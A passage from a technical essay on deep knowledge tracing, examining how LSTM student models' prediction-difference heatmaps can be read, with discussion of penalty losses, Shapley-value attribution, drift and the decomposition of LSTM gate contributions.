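| EdNet | not given | not given | .70 | .68 | .67 |

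On version (b), the source of the first heatmap, the AUC falls from .82 to .72 and DKT loses its entire advantage over PFA. On EdNet, the AUC falls only from .70 to .68. The drop is about .10 on versions (a) and (b) of the 2009–10 data and between .02 and .04 on the other datasets.

The experiment establishes that DKT uses the order of answers across skills. The AUC is higher when the answers are in their real order, so the order helped to predict what students did next. Ding and Larson call this information irrelevant, but that doesn't follow from the experiment. Khajah and colleagues suggest that the order helps because a student who is distracted for a while will do badly on several questions in a row, whatever skills they require. Rearranging the data loses this information, since neighbouring answers may then come from different days or moods. Someone who wants to know what a student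 has mastered may still prefer a model that ignores temporary distraction, but DKT is trained to predict the next answer.

The result also fits poorly with another of Ding and Larson's conclusions, that DKT behaves more like PFA than like BKT. PFA only counts successes and failures, so the rearrangement wouldn't change its predictions, but the network lost .10 of AUC. The network therefore can't have been just counting, or estimating a fixed ability from the average of all the student's answers. An estimate of ability that gives more weight to recent answers would fit both this experiment and the broad bands in the heatmaps.

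Other researchers disagree about how well DKT handles mixed practice. *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model* (Vie and Kashima, 2023) cites *Does Deep Knowledge Tracing Model Interactions Among Skills?* (Montero, Arora and colleagues, 2018) as showing that DKT traces knowledge effectively even when the skills alternate, and shares information between them.

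### A recurrent layer without training

For the last experiment, Ding and Larson gave the LSTM random weights and trained only the final layer, which turns the hidden state into predictions. Other researchers had done the same with sentence classifiers and found that the untrained networks did almost as well as trained ones.

DKT gave a similar result. The untrained network's AUC was .79 on version (b), compared with .82 for the trained network, and .67 on EdNet, compared with .70. It kept about 91% of the trained network's advantage over chance (.5) on version (b) and 85% on EdNet. The loss looks larger in the squared correlation between predictions and answers, which fell from .31 to .26 on version (b) and from .11 to .08 on EdNet, or to 84% and 73% of the trained network's values.

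Ding and Larson infer that the recurrent layer doesn't properly learn how the answers in a sequence are related. They think DKT may be accurate mainly because it projects the answers into a space with so many dimensions that a simple linear layer can separate them. Vie and Kashima similarly conclude that the final layer is mainly responsible for DKT's good predictions.

However, a random recurrent layer still has a memory. Different histories generally lead to different hidden states, with recent answers usually having the most influence, and the trained final layer can use those differences. In a network with 200 hidden units and 124 skills, this layer has 24,924 adjustable parameters (200 weights and one constant for each skill), far more than the four per skill in BKT. Some of the accuracy doesn't require memory, because the constants can reflect how easy each skill is. In Piech and colleagues'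 experiments, a baseline that always predicted the average success rate for each exercise had an AUC of .62 on ASSISTments.

The experiment therefore shows that most of DKT's accuracy doesn't depend on training the recurrent layer. The trained layer's states may still be meaningful, since two networks can reach a similar AUC in different ways. A heatmap of the untrained network for the same 23 answers would have been a useful comparison. If it had the same broad bands, they would be unlikely to come from what the trained recurrent layer had learned about students.

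### General ability or separate skills?

Ding and Larson's conclusion has a precise counterpart in item response theory, a statistical method for analysing tests. In its simplest form, each student has one ability θ and each question or skill k has a difficulty β_k:

logit of a correct answer = θ − β_k

If the ability can change with each answer, subtracting two successive predictions removes the difficulty:

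change in the logit for skill k = θ_t − θ_(t−1)

If DKT tracked only a single ability, the change in logits at each step would be the same for every skill, so each row of a heatmap drawn in logits would have one uniform colour. In probabilities, the shades within a row would vary, but all the cells would still have the same sign. Ding and Larson report that most predictions move together, whereas a pure ability model requires all of them to, and they don't measure how uniform the rows are.

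A model that tracks each skill separately can also produce a row in which every estimate rises. The invented model, for example, keeps a logit for each skill, and all three estimates rose after each of the student's first two answers. To tell the two kinds of model apart, an analyst has to check whether the sizes of the changes depend on the skill practised.

Real skills are correlated, so a good model should raise or lower many predictions together. Yeung and Yeung looked at cases where a question on ordering fractions came straight after one on ordering positive decimals. Of the 448 wrong answers on decimals, 367 (82%) were followed by a wrong answer on fractions. Of the 1,702 correct answers on decimals, only 159 (9%) were. When fractions came first, the figures were 80% and 5%. Decimals and fractions are closely related, but Khajah and colleagues found a connection across skills in general.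 In ASSISTments, a student's accuracy on the skills practised so far had a correlation of .39 with their accuracy on the next one. General ability therefore helps predict a student's answers, but a correlation of .39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation, which leaves plenty for skill-specific knowledge to explain.

Models that give each student a single ability do predict well. Wilson and colleagues, most of whom worked at the educational technology company Knewton, compared DKT with three versions of item response theory on ASSISTments, a set of algebra records and Knewton data. The item response models matched or beat DKT on all three. On ASSISTments and the algebra records, a student's whole history predicted the next answer at least as well as the most recent answers did, which suggests that a fixed ability is sufficient for those datasets. The comparison wasn't entirely even,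 because DKT was too slow to train with the finest question labels on two of the datasets.

Wilson and colleagues also found a problem with the original figure of .86. About a quarter of the rows in the raw ASSISTments data were duplicates, which occurred when one question was linked to several skills. The duplicates came one after another, so at each repeated row DKT's input already included the answer it was supposed to predict. Wilson and colleagues could reproduce the .86 only when they left the duplicates in.

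Khajah and colleagues extended BKT with forgetting, a general ability for each student and a procedure that groups related exercises into skills. On ASSISTments, they found that ordinary BKT scored .73, above the .67 that Piech and colleagues had reported, and that forgetting alone raised it to .83. Adding ability also helped, but combining it with forgetting gave no further gain. This suggests that DKT's advantage comes from recent performance as much as from ability. With all three additions, BKT scored .80 against DKT's .75 on simulated students, .846 against .836 on Spanish exercises, and .75 against .76 on a university engineering course.

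None of these comparisons proves that DKT itself is an ability model. They show that a simple model can predict equally well, and two models with the same accuracy can still respond differently to a particular answer. Piech and colleagues' paper contains some direct evidence for the other side. They gave the network one correct answer on exercise i and recorded its prediction for exercise j at the next step, y(j|i). They then computed the influence of i on j:

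J_ij = y(j|i) / Σ_k y(j|k)

According to Piech and colleagues, these numbers show which exercises are prerequisites for others. A pure ability model couldn't do this, because the exercise that raised its ability estimate most would have the greatest influence on every other exercise, and the ranking of influences would be the same for every exercise j. Piech and colleagues' test uses one answer, while Ding and Larson's imaginary student gives 100. DKT could well retain information about the skill at first and lose it over a long run of answers.

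Vie and Kashima offer a compromise by writing DKT's prediction for skill k as a sigmoid of h_t · v_k + w_k, where h_t is the hidden state and v_k and w_k are learned numbers for the skill. This is the formula of item response theory with several abilities per student instead of one, except that the hidden state changes with every answer. DKT can therefore represent anything from one general ability to many partly separate ones, and its training determines how far it separates them.

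They then reduced the network's contribution to a single number per student and added learned numbers for the question and skill, along with counts of earlier successes and failures. On the records of 536 students doing fraction exercises, the new model's AUC was .944, compared with .844 for the better of two DKT versions. On ASSISTments it was .726, compared with .701 for DKT, but logistic regression with the same counts and no recurrent network reached .748. One general number plus a record for each skill worked better than DKT's full hidden state. However, the new model also received information that DKT lacked, so the gain may not come from the simpler representation alone.

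*Evaluating Multi-Knowledge Component Interpretability of Deep Knowledge Tracing Models in Programming* tests skills more directly, using programming exercises that each require several skills. The researchers labelled by hand which skills students had applied correctly, so they could check predictions for individual skills as well as for whole problems. DKT had limited success tracking multiple skills, especially when the submitted program was wrong. This supports Ding and Larson's doubts about reading a column as a student's mastery of one skill.

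DKT's predictions contain a large general component that gives more weight to recent answers, so the columns are not independent measurements. The stronger claim, that DKT learns ability *instead of* skills, rests on an artificial test and on two students whom Ding and Larson chose for display. Two heatmaps are too few to estimate how much of the change in a typical row is specific to the skill.

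### Penalties on wavering predictions

Ding and Larson suggested adding a term to the loss that penalises unexpected changes. Yeung and Yeung had already tried this in 2018. Yeung and Yeung attributed the wrong-way changes to the loss, which depends only on the prediction for the next answer. If students often get a decimals question wrong and then a fractions question wrong, the network learns to lower its prediction for fractions after a mistake on decimals. The loss doesn't penalise it for raising its prediction for decimals at the same time.

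One might argue that such a pattern reveals a prerequisite, with the mistake on decimals showing that the student isn't ready for fractions. Yeung and Yeung reject this because mistakes predict each other about equally well in both directions. They propose a new loss:

L′ = L + λ_r r + λ_1 w_1 + λ_2 w_2²

L is the original loss. The term r is the average error of the new prediction for the question that the student has just answered, so it pulls that prediction towards the answer. The terms w_1 and w_2² are the average absolute and average squared step differences over all skills, so they penalise the same differences that a prediction-difference heatmap displays. The λs set the weight of each penalty.

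The next table compares networks trained with and without the penalties. The last column converts Yeung and Yeung's check into the percentage of steps at which the prediction for the answered skill rose after a correct answer or fell after an incorrect one, assuming no change was exactly zero.

| Dataset | AUC for next answer | Average absolute step difference | Moves in the direction of the answer |
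|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | .821 → .823 | .083 → .023 | 65% → 72% |
| ASSISTments 2015 | .737 → .737 | .028 → .012 | 81% → 91% |
| ASSISTments Challenge | .734 → .729 | .069 → .015 | 56% → 65% |
| Statics 2011 | .816 → .835 | .136 → .007 | 37% → 74% |
| Simulated students | .826 → .826 | .043 → .020 | 42% → 95% |

The changes became much smaller, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved on every dataset except one. On ASSISTments 2009, the prediction for the answered skill moved towards the student's answer by .057 on average, up from .016, while the average change over all skills fell to about a quarter of its earlier size. A larger share of the change therefore went to the skill the student had practised.

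Even with the penalties, between 9% and 35% of the changes in predictions on real data went the wrong way, falling after correct answers or rising after incorrect ones. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019), which uses Yeung and Yeung's code, however, describes the penalties as eliminating such changes.

The smaller step differences are also weak evidence that the network models students' knowledge better. Yeung and Yeung penalised these differences in training and then used them to measure success, and they chose their settings partly by the consistency scores. The AUC is more independent, but it covers only predictions for the skill that comes up next. Yeung and Yeung acknowledge that they can't say how small the changes should be, and that they have no measure of accuracy for skills the student hasn't practised. The penalty will make the network's heatmap paler whether or not the student's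 knowledge is really that stable.

*Survey of Loss Augmented Knowledge Tracing* (2025) presents a simplified form of the method, with a single penalty on the absolute difference between successive estimates. It says the penalty discourages sudden changes unless the student's answers strongly support them. However, the formula penalises changes of the same size equally, whether or not they are justified. The exception arises only indirectly, when a change improves the prediction of the next answer enough to outweigh the penalty. The original loss doesn't cover most skills at a given step, so often nothing offsets the penalty on them.

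### Targets for the other skills

Zhang and colleagues addressed this gap in 2022. They cite an example in which a student answers three questions on a skill incorrectly, while DKT gives the third a 100% chance of being correct. The student answers the next three correctly, and the predictions fall. Zhang and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the missing checks, and they fill them in. If a student next answers a question on some skill ten steps later, they use that answer as the target for the skill at all the steps in between. Writing â for the filled-in answers, the loss becomes the average of

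l(y_(t,k), â_(t+1,k))

over all students, steps and skills, where l is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. Steps after a student's last answer on a skill have no target, so the loss leaves them out.

This changes what the model predicts as well as how smoothly its predictions vary. Each entry now estimates whether the student will answer correctly the next time the skill comes up, however far away that is. Outputs at successive steps refer to the same future answer until the student gives it, so their differences are easier to interpret. But the target stays constant during the gap, so if the student learns the skill halfway through by practising something related, the filled-in answers will mark the skill as known from the start of the gap.

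Zhang and colleagues tested the new loss on data from a tutor for fraction arithmetic. The problems have several steps, such as converting a numerator and then entering the answer. They trained one network with the original loss and one with the new loss, then compared heatmaps of the predictions for the same student. With the original loss, the predictions for three skills in adding fractions with different denominators switched repeatedly between high and low, even though the student kept getting them right. With the new loss, the predictions rose and stayed high.

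The charts show an obvious improvement, but they cover only one student, and Zhang and colleagues give no AUC or other measure of accuracy. One would expect training on targets that stay constant between answers to make predictions smoother. To show that the predictions are also more accurate, the researchers would have to compare them with later answers from many students, including answers given long after the prediction.

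Yamkovenko, Hogg and colleagues at Khan Academy make a related complaint in *Practical Evaluation of Deep Knowledge Tracing Models for use in Learning Platforms* (2025). They write that many papers concentrate on how well the models perform and don't discuss the practical difficulties of using them. Consistency is one such difficulty, because a tutor that uses the whole output vector to choose exercises relies on predictions that the AUC doesn't cover.

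The general pattern in Ding and Larson's heatmaps also appeared with the new loss. The student in Zhang and colleagues' charts began with ten problems on adding fractions with the same denominator. During these problems, both networks raised their predictions for multiplication and for fractions with different denominators, neither of which the student had attempted yet.

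## Is the change at a step the contribution of that step's input?

At step 9 of the first heatmap by Ding and Larson, most predictions fell even though the student had just answered correctly. The output after a new answer depends on that answer, but also on everything the network read earlier and how the network carries it forward. The drop is therefore strange only if we attribute the whole change to the latest answer, which is easy to do because each row has its input printed beside it.

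### The differences always add up

Let y_0 be the output before the first item and y_T the output after the last one. The step differences then add up like this:

(y_1 − y_0) + (y_2 − y_1) + … + (y_T − y_(T−1)) = y_T − y_0

Step differences satisfy completeness, which means they add up exactly to the overall change in the prediction. The sum telescopes, because every output between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once.

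Many attribution methods need careful construction to achieve completeness, but prediction differences satisfy it automatically. The proof uses no facts about the network, so it also holds for a network with random weights, or for any list of numbers. It can't show that each difference is the right share of the total to assign to that step's input. If an analyst moved 0.1 from step 3 to step 7, the total would still be correct.

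The same problem comes up in finance. Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021), in *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, divide an investment process's performance among features that its manager can switch on or off, such as a limit on borrowing or a new forecast. A common method, sequential attribution, switches the features on one at a time and credits each with the change that follows. Step differences credit the items of a sequence in the same way. Moehle and colleagues prove that sequential attribution is complete but not fair in their sense, because two features with identical effects can get different shares depending on which comes first.

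The change in output at each step is the marginal effect of that step's input, given only the earlier inputs. For example, the change at step 3 does not depend on the input at step 4.

### "Not good" in two orders

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a text is positive, and gives .5 for an empty text, .4 for "not", .8 for "good" and .2 for "not good". As the model reads "not good", its output goes from .5 to .4 to .2, so the step differences are −.1 for "not" and −.2 for "good". A heatmap of these differences would show "good" as the more negative word, although by itself "good" raises the score from .5 to .8.

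The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, treats the inputs as players who join a team one after another. It gives each player the average of their marginal effects over all the orders in which the team could form. Writing v(S) for the model's output when it knows only the inputs in S, the Shapley value of input i among n inputs is

φ_i = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [v(i and the inputs before it) − v(the inputs before it)]

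Two words have only two orders:

| Order in which the words become known | Credit to "not" | Credit to "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | .4 − .5 = −.1 | .2 − .4 = −.2 |
| "good", then "not" | .2 − .8 = −.6 | .8 − .5 = +.3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −.35 | +.05 |

The words keep their places in the sentence, and only the order in which they are revealed to the model changes, so its input is never "good not". Every row of the table adds up to −.3, but the Shapley value is negative for "not" and slightly positive for "good", which is closer to how most people would explain the phrase.

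*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) proves that an input's Shapley value is the average of its contributions when the inputs are added in every possible order. A step difference is therefore one term in that average, out of two terms for a two-word phrase and 3,628,800 for a ten-word sentence.

The two answers differ because the words interact. Starting from .5, "not" alone lowers the score by .1 and "good" alone raises it by .3. If these effects added up, "not good" would score .7. It scores .2, so the interaction is −.5. With two inputs, the Shapley value splits the interaction equally, subtracting .25 from each word's contribution. Step differences assign all of it to the later word, which changes the contribution of "good" from +.3 to −.2.

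An interaction can also hide an input completely. For example, a hospital model might put a patient's risk at .1 and raise it to .7 after a fever at hour 1 and low blood pressure at hour 2. In one version, the model raises the risk only if both signs are present. In another, either sign alone raises it to .7 and having both adds nothing. The table shows the credit for the fever, then for the blood pressure.

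| Method | Model needs both signs | Either sign is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Step differences | 0, +.6 | +.6, 0 |
| Occlusion differences | +.6, +.6 | 0, 0 |
| Each sign on its own | 0, 0 | +.6, +.6 |
| Shapley values | +.3, +.3 | +.3, +.3 |

A heatmap attributes the whole change to the later sign when the model needs both, and to the earlier sign when either is enough. Occlusion, which removes one sign at a time from the finished record, does no better. Its differences sum to twice the total change when both signs are needed and to zero when either is enough. Moehle and colleagues use the either-is-enough case to show that both one-at-a-time methods fail completeness, and they consider an equal split the intuitive answer in both cases.

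A white row, where the output doesn't change, can mean that the input had no effect on the network, that earlier inputs had already provided the same information, or that the input will affect the output only in combination with a later one.

Shapley values can also leave out how inputs interact. The value of +.05 for "good" is the average of its effects in the two orders, −.2 and +.3, so it doesn't show that the sign depends on "not".

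### Why the order of arrival is special

*Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) argues that there is no theoretical reason to prefer any one order, so it makes sense to average over all of them. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) makes a similar case for banks that need to explain why two forecasts differ. Replacing the old inputs with the new ones in sequence accounts for the gap exactly, but changing the order can change each input's share considerably.

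In those settings, the analyst chooses the order, whereas a recurrent network reads its inputs in a definite order, as does the nurse watching the monitor. At hour 1, the blood pressure reading from hour 2 doesn't exist yet. An explanation of how the predicted risk changed when the fever appeared should therefore ignore later readings, as the step difference does.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, provide a formal basis for using a particular order. The ordinary Shapley value is the only method that satisfies four axioms:

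- efficiency: the shares add up to the total
- linearity: the shares for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the shares for each model
- nullity: an input that never changes the output gets zero
- symmetry: inputs that are interchangeable get equal shares

Frye and colleagues drop symmetry. If one input is known to cause another, they argue, an analyst may want to credit the cause even though both carry the same information. Their asymmetric Shapley values replace the equal weights 1/n! with any weights w(π) on the orders π that add up to 1. For a time series, they put all the weight on the order of arrival. Only one term of the average remains:

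φ_t = v(x_1 … x_t) − v(x_1 … x_(t−1))

If v of a prefix is the network's output after reading it, the step difference is the marginal contribution of that step's input when inputs are added in reading order. Step differences therefore satisfy the Shapley axioms of efficiency, linearity and nullity, and fail only symmetry.

Frye and colleagues define v differently. They always run the model on complete sequences, filling in the unknown items with plausible values and averaging the outputs. Their values match the step differences only if the output after each prefix equals the average final output over all plausible continuations. An ideal forecaster of one fixed outcome, such as whether a patient will survive, would meet this condition. A model that estimates whether the patient has sepsis *now* generally wouldn't, because the answer can change before the record ends.

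One experiment computed asymmetric Shapley values for a recurrent network that classifies one-second recordings of brain activity, each 178 steps long, as seizure or no seizure. Averaged over the data, these values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values stayed within a factor of ten across the whole recording. Most seizures last 30 to 120 seconds, so a one-second recording is an arbitrary snapshot, and no part of it should be more informative than another. The early steps got the credit because they came first and the later steps largely repeated information the network already had.

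The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary Shapley values also used a cruder way of filling in unknown steps. But Frye and colleagues confirmed the meaning of the asymmetric values separately by training a new classifier on every prefix length. Its accuracy closely followed the running total of the values. The values are therefore useful for judging how soon one can stop reading, but they are a poor guide to where in the recording the signs of a seizure are.

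*cc-Shapley* (2026) raises another objection, about inputs that are effects of the outcome rather than causes. Suppose an illness causes a fever, which then causes a fast pulse. If the order follows the causes, the fever comes first and the pulse gets no credit, because it adds nothing once the model has the fever as input. If the chain ran from pulse to fever to illness, the pulse would come first and get credit. The paper calls this behaviour inconsistent. Most readings in a hospital are symptoms, so a heatmap will regularly give no colour to later symptoms that would have been informative by themselves.

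Shapley values take more computation than step differences because they need the output for every subset of the inputs, which is 8,388,608 subsets for Ding and Larson's student with 23 answers. *TimeSHAP* (2020), a Shapley method for recurrent models, reduces the work by treating all the older events as a single input, on the assumption that they usually matter little. Asymmetric Shapley values, which restrict the orders in which inputs are added, can also take less computation. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) prove in *Beyond Shapley* that in some settings these values can be computed exactly in polynomial time, while ordinary Shapley values are intractable.

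Most of the subsets are sequences that the network would never encounter. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) points out that almost all reordered sentences lie outside a language model's training data, and text with random gaps is often just as odd. Shapley values give a fairer division, but they rely on the model's outputs for these strange inputs. Methods such as *DeltaSHAP* also apply Shapley values to the individual features behind a change.

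### Changes that come from earlier inputs

Sometimes the newest input doesn't cause the change, even in combination with earlier ones. Leung and colleagues describe a case in which a signal appears at one step but the prediction only changes several steps later. For example, a network might not respond to a low reading until it has persisted for several steps. The heatmap will show the change beside whichever input arrives at that later step.

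Kim and colleagues prove a formula that separates these sources. It applies to attribution methods that are linear and complete and that use a fixed baseline. For a network that keeps its whole history, it becomes:

change at step t = credit of x_t + total change in the credit of all earlier inputs

Their own models look only at a window of recent readings, so they need a third term for readings that have dropped out of the window. The predicted risk could fall simply because an alarming reading left the window. They also describe a hypothetical patient whose risk rises from 80% to 85% at an hour with no new measurements, when the software has only carried the old values forward. The rise is a delayed effect of the earlier readings.

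In the three-skill model from the worked example, for example, each logit shrinks to 0.8 of its value at each step, and then the new answer's contribution is added. After two correct answers on skill A, A's logit is 1.8, with 0.8 from the first answer and 1.0 from the second. After a correct answer on B, A's logit is 1.64, with 0.64 and 0.8 from the two old answers and 0.2 from the new one. The old answers' contributions fell by a total of 0.36 and the new answer added 0.2, so the logit changed by −0.16.

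### Drift

Drift is the part of a step difference that would occur even if the new input carried no information. In the three-skill model, only the shrinkage would remain, which at step 3 would lower A's logit from 1.8 to 1.44 and its probability from .858 to .808. The real answer raises the probability from there to .838. The table splits every skill's step difference in the same way.

| Skill | Before step 3 | After an input that adds nothing | After the real answer | Drift | Effect of the answer | Step difference |
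|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .858 | .808 | .838 | −.050 | +.029 | −.021 |
| B | .673 | .640 | .829 | −.032 | +.188 | +.156 |
| C | .589 | .572 | .620 | −.018 | +.048 | +.031 |

(The parts for C don't quite add up because of rounding.)

With the drift separated out, the answer's effect is positive for all three skills, including A, whose cell on the heatmap is cold.

This split also depends on the order. If the answer acts before the shrinkage, its effect on A is +.023 and the drift is −.043. In logits, the two parts are +0.2 and −0.36 in either order, because the effects in this model are additive on that scale, though those in a trained network may not be additive on any scale.

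A row can also be white even though drift is occurring. If the student kept answering questions on A correctly, A's logit would approach 5. At that level, drift removes 1 at each step and the correct answer adds 1, so the step difference is zero. The logits for B and C settle at 2 and 1 in the same way. If the student then answers a question on B correctly, A's logit falls to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 = 4.2, because drift still removes 1 but the correct answer on B adds only 0.2.

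The student in Ding and Larson's example had also just switched skills when the predictions fell at step 9, so drift could explain the drop. Earlier answers may have raised the estimates for many skills, and the correct answer on skill 113 may have raised the other skills' estimates too little to offset the fading of those earlier increases.

This explanation is untested, and the switch of skill may have lowered the predictions. To distinguish the two, an analyst could rerun the network up to step 8 and then give it an uninformative input. If the predictions fall about as much as before, drift is the better explanation. If they hardly move, the fall came from something in the real input.

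### What counts as an uninformative input?

The three-skill model makes the test look easy because its shrinkage is a separate rule that takes no notice of the student's answer. An LSTM has no such rule. The forget gate, which determines how much of the cell state survives, takes the new input as one of its arguments:

f_t = σ(W_f · [h_(t−1), x_t] + b_f)

The network may forget far more after one answer than after another. Fading therefore can't be measured without an input, so the analyst has to choose one to stand for no information. The amount of drift depends on that choice.

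A vector of zeros is the simplest replacement for a step's input. Every real DKT input contains a single 1, so training never includes an all-zero vector and the network's response to it may be arbitrary. Hospital data is often standardized so that zero means an average reading, which would look like a sudden recovery in a patient whose blood pressure has been dangerously low for hours.

Repeating the last reading is more realistic than substituting zeros or averages. Kim and colleagues scored how far substituted values departed from realistic data in intensive care records. Zeros scored .840, averages .222 and repeated readings .093, with lower scores being more realistic. But a realistic value can still be informative. For example, another hour of blood pressure readings is reassuring if they are stable but not if they are low. Repeating a student's last input would add another correct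 or incorrect answer, which is clearly evidence about the student.

A more principled choice is to average over the inputs that could have come next:

drift at step t = average of F(x_1 … x_(t−1), x′) over plausible next inputs x′, minus y_(t−1)

This measures drift, the change expected in the output before the new input is seen. The generator that Tonekaboni and colleagues train for unobserved features could supply the plausible inputs, but they don't use it to measure drift. Their importance score for the full set of features at a step equals the entire shift in the prediction since the previous step, so it attributes any drift to the newest readings.

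For an ideal forecaster of one fixed outcome, the average change is zero, because a forecast that could be expected to rise should already have been higher. But knowledge tracing doesn't have a fixed outcome, because students learn. In the earlier BKT example, the predicted probability of a correct answer starts at .48. It becomes about .74 after a correct answer and about .32 after an incorrect one. Weighting these by .48 and .52 gives .522, so BKT drifts upwards by .042 on average. This is sensible because the model allows for learning during the exercise. Drift therefore isn't necessarily a flaw, and it can be upward as well as downward, as it is in the three-skill model.

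For DKT, the average is easy to compute if the analyst keeps the question fixed. The network's own prediction p for that skill supplies the weights:

p × F(…, correct) + (1 − p) × F(…, incorrect)

At step 9, this average would show how the predictions change when a question on skill 113 arrives but its result is unknown. A fall in the average would point to fading or the change of skill, and any further change in the predictions would be due to the correct answer. Averaging over the skills that the tutor might have chosen could then separate the effect of fading from that of the change of skill. This would require a model of how the tutor picks questions, and the result would depend on how accurate that model is.

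### Temporal output scores

In *Deep Motif Dashboard*, Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues (2016) plot the outputs for successive prefixes without subtracting each from the next, and call them temporal output scores. Their networks read 101 letters of DNA and predict whether a certain protein, one that helps switch genes on or off, binds to that DNA. To see where in the sequence the prediction changes, they feed a network the first letter, then the first two, and so on up to the full sequence. Their networks are bidirectional, so they rerun the network on each prefix instead of reading the outputs from one pass, and then repeat the procedure from the other end.

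In most of the sequences they inspected, the output switched from "no binding" to "binding" near a motif, a short pattern that biologists already associate with the protein. To test this more systematically, they took the nine-letter stretch with the strongest change from a negative to a positive score in each of 500 binding sequences per protein, and checked it against the known motifs. They did the same with saliency maps, which use gradients to estimate how sensitive the final output is to each letter. The table gives the average number of matches over the 57 proteins with known motifs.

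| Network | Matches from temporal output scores | Matches from saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 53.5 of 500 | 138.6 of 500 |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 113.2 of 500 | 168.1 of 500 |

The changes in the output located known motifs much less often than the gradients did. This fits the problem of late credit, because a network may need to read most of a motif before its output responds. But the gradients aren't necessarily more faithful, since a network may rely on letters outside the known motifs. Lanchantin and colleagues report that their recurrent network sometimes reached a confident prediction without focusing on the motif.

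The design of these networks also distorts the scores. The final layer receives the average of the hidden states rather than the last one, so in the forward direction the new state at step t has a weight of 1/t, which is half at step 2 and about 1% at step 101. The same shift in the hidden state therefore changes the average far more at the start of the sequence than at the end, whatever the DNA contains.

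Later experiments applied temporal output scores to LSTMs that classified handwritten digits and recordings of heartbeats. The networks tended to predict one default class early in a sequence, and some switched to another class only late. The researchers concluded that a plot of the scores shows when a prediction changed but not how much each step contributed to it. For example, the first part of a digit image is usually blank, so an early prediction of one digit isn't based on any evidence for it. When the output later moves away from this default, the size of the change depends partly on the value it started from.

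### When only the last output was trained

The training loss can leave these classifiers' earlier outputs almost completely unconstrained. The film-review network from the beginning has the same weakness, because it was trained only on its final answer.

Suppose every training sequence has 101 items and the loss depends only on the output after item 101. Two networks could make the same final prediction for every sequence, and so have the same loss, even if their outputs after item 50 were completely different. One might update its output as evidence arrives. The other might store the evidence in hidden units that have zero weight in the final layer, count the steps, and transfer the evidence to units with nonzero weight at the last step. The first network's heatmap would show changes spread over many steps, while the second's would show one large change in the last row. In both cases, the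 step differences would add up to y_T − y_0.

Training may not produce anything so extreme, and the final layer uses the same weights at every step, which limits how far the outputs can diverge. Training on sequences of different lengths also helps. If some film reviews end after 50 words, the loss measures the output at word 50, but only for complete reviews. The first 50 words of a longer review may stop mid-sentence, and the network wasn't trained to classify texts like that. Averaging the hidden states, as Lanchantin and colleagues do, gives every state some influence on the loss, but the loss still doesn't measure the prediction for a shortened sequence.

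An analyst can check how reliable the early outputs are by cutting off many test sequences at the same step and comparing the outputs with the true labels. Among prefixes that score about .8, roughly 80% should belong to the positive class. If far fewer do, the network's output at that step isn't working as a prediction, so a change in it can't be read as a change of prediction. Target replication addresses the cause by training the network to output the final answer at every step. But this produces a different network, whose heatmap may not show how the original network produced its outputs.

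## What inside the network produces a change?

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so its predictions can change only if its hidden state changes. An LSTM's hidden state can change because the network erases stored content, stores new content, or passes a larger or smaller share of its memory to the output. All three look the same on a heatmap, but an analyst with access to the network's internal values can tell them apart.

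### From the hidden state to the prediction

An LSTM computes six vectors at each step. Ding and Larson give these equations for their student model, in slightly different notation:

- forget gate: f_t = σ(W_f · [h_(t−1), x_t] + b_f)
- input gate: i_t = σ(W_i · [h_(t−1), x_t] + b_i)
- output gate: o_t = σ(W_o · [h_(t−1), x_t] + b_o)
- new content: g_t = tanh(W_g · [h_(t−1), x_t] + b_g)
- cell state: c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ g_t
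- hidden state: h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The sigmoid σ keeps every gate between 0 and 1, and tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. The cell state is the network's memory, but the final layer receives only the hidden state, which is the output gate multiplied by the tanh of the cell state.

For output k, the final layer computes a logit from the hidden state, using a vector of output weights v_k and a constant b_k:

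z_(t,k) = v_k · h_t + b_k

Subtracting the previous logit removes the constant:

z_(t,k) − z_(t−1,k) = v_k · (h_t − h_(t−1))

A heatmap drawn in logits therefore shows the change in the hidden state, multiplied by the output weights. This product is a sum over hidden units, so the analyst can list how much each unit contributed to a given heatmap cell. With a softmax output, the product gives the change in a class's raw score. If there are two classes, the difference between their raw scores is the log odds.

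### Forgetting, writing and the output gate

The change in the logit splits into three parts:

- forgetting: v_k · (o_(t−1) ⊙ [tanh(f_t ⊙ c_(t−1)) − tanh(c_(t−1))])
- writing: v_k · (o_(t−1) ⊙ [tanh(c_t) − tanh(f_t ⊙ c_(t−1))])
- output gate: v_k · ((o_t − o_(t−1)) ⊙ tanh(c_t))

The parts add up exactly because the intermediate terms cancel. The output gate can change the prediction on its own, as in a network with one hidden unit, an output weight of 5 and no constant. Its cell state is 1 and stays at 1 in the next step because the network erases nothing and adds nothing. If the output gate opens from .2 to .9, the hidden state rises from .15 to .69 and the predicted probability from .68 to .97. The heatmap shows a strong rise beside the newest input, although the cell state has not changed.

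A change usually has all three parts. Suppose instead that the forget gate is .5, the network adds .3 to the cell state, and the output gate opens from .5 to .9. The cell state falls from 1 to .8, but the probability rises from .870 to .952. The table splits the change in the logit in two ways, first by updating the memory before the output gate and then by updating the output gate before the memory.

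| Part | Memory first | Output gate first |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | −0.749 | −1.348 |
| Writing | +0.505 | +0.909 |
| Output gate | +1.328 | +1.523 |
| Total | +1.084 | +1.084 |

The signs agree, but the contribution from forgetting is almost twice as large in the second column, because the wider gate passes more of the loss to the output. Neither order is more correct, so an analyst could report both or average over all possible orders, as the Shapley value does.

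Splitting a change into forgetting and writing shows which mechanism produced it, but not whether it came from the new input or earlier ones. All the gates depend on both the new input and the previous hidden state, so what the network writes can depend on much earlier inputs. The new input can also cause forgetting, so the forgetting part is not the same as drift.

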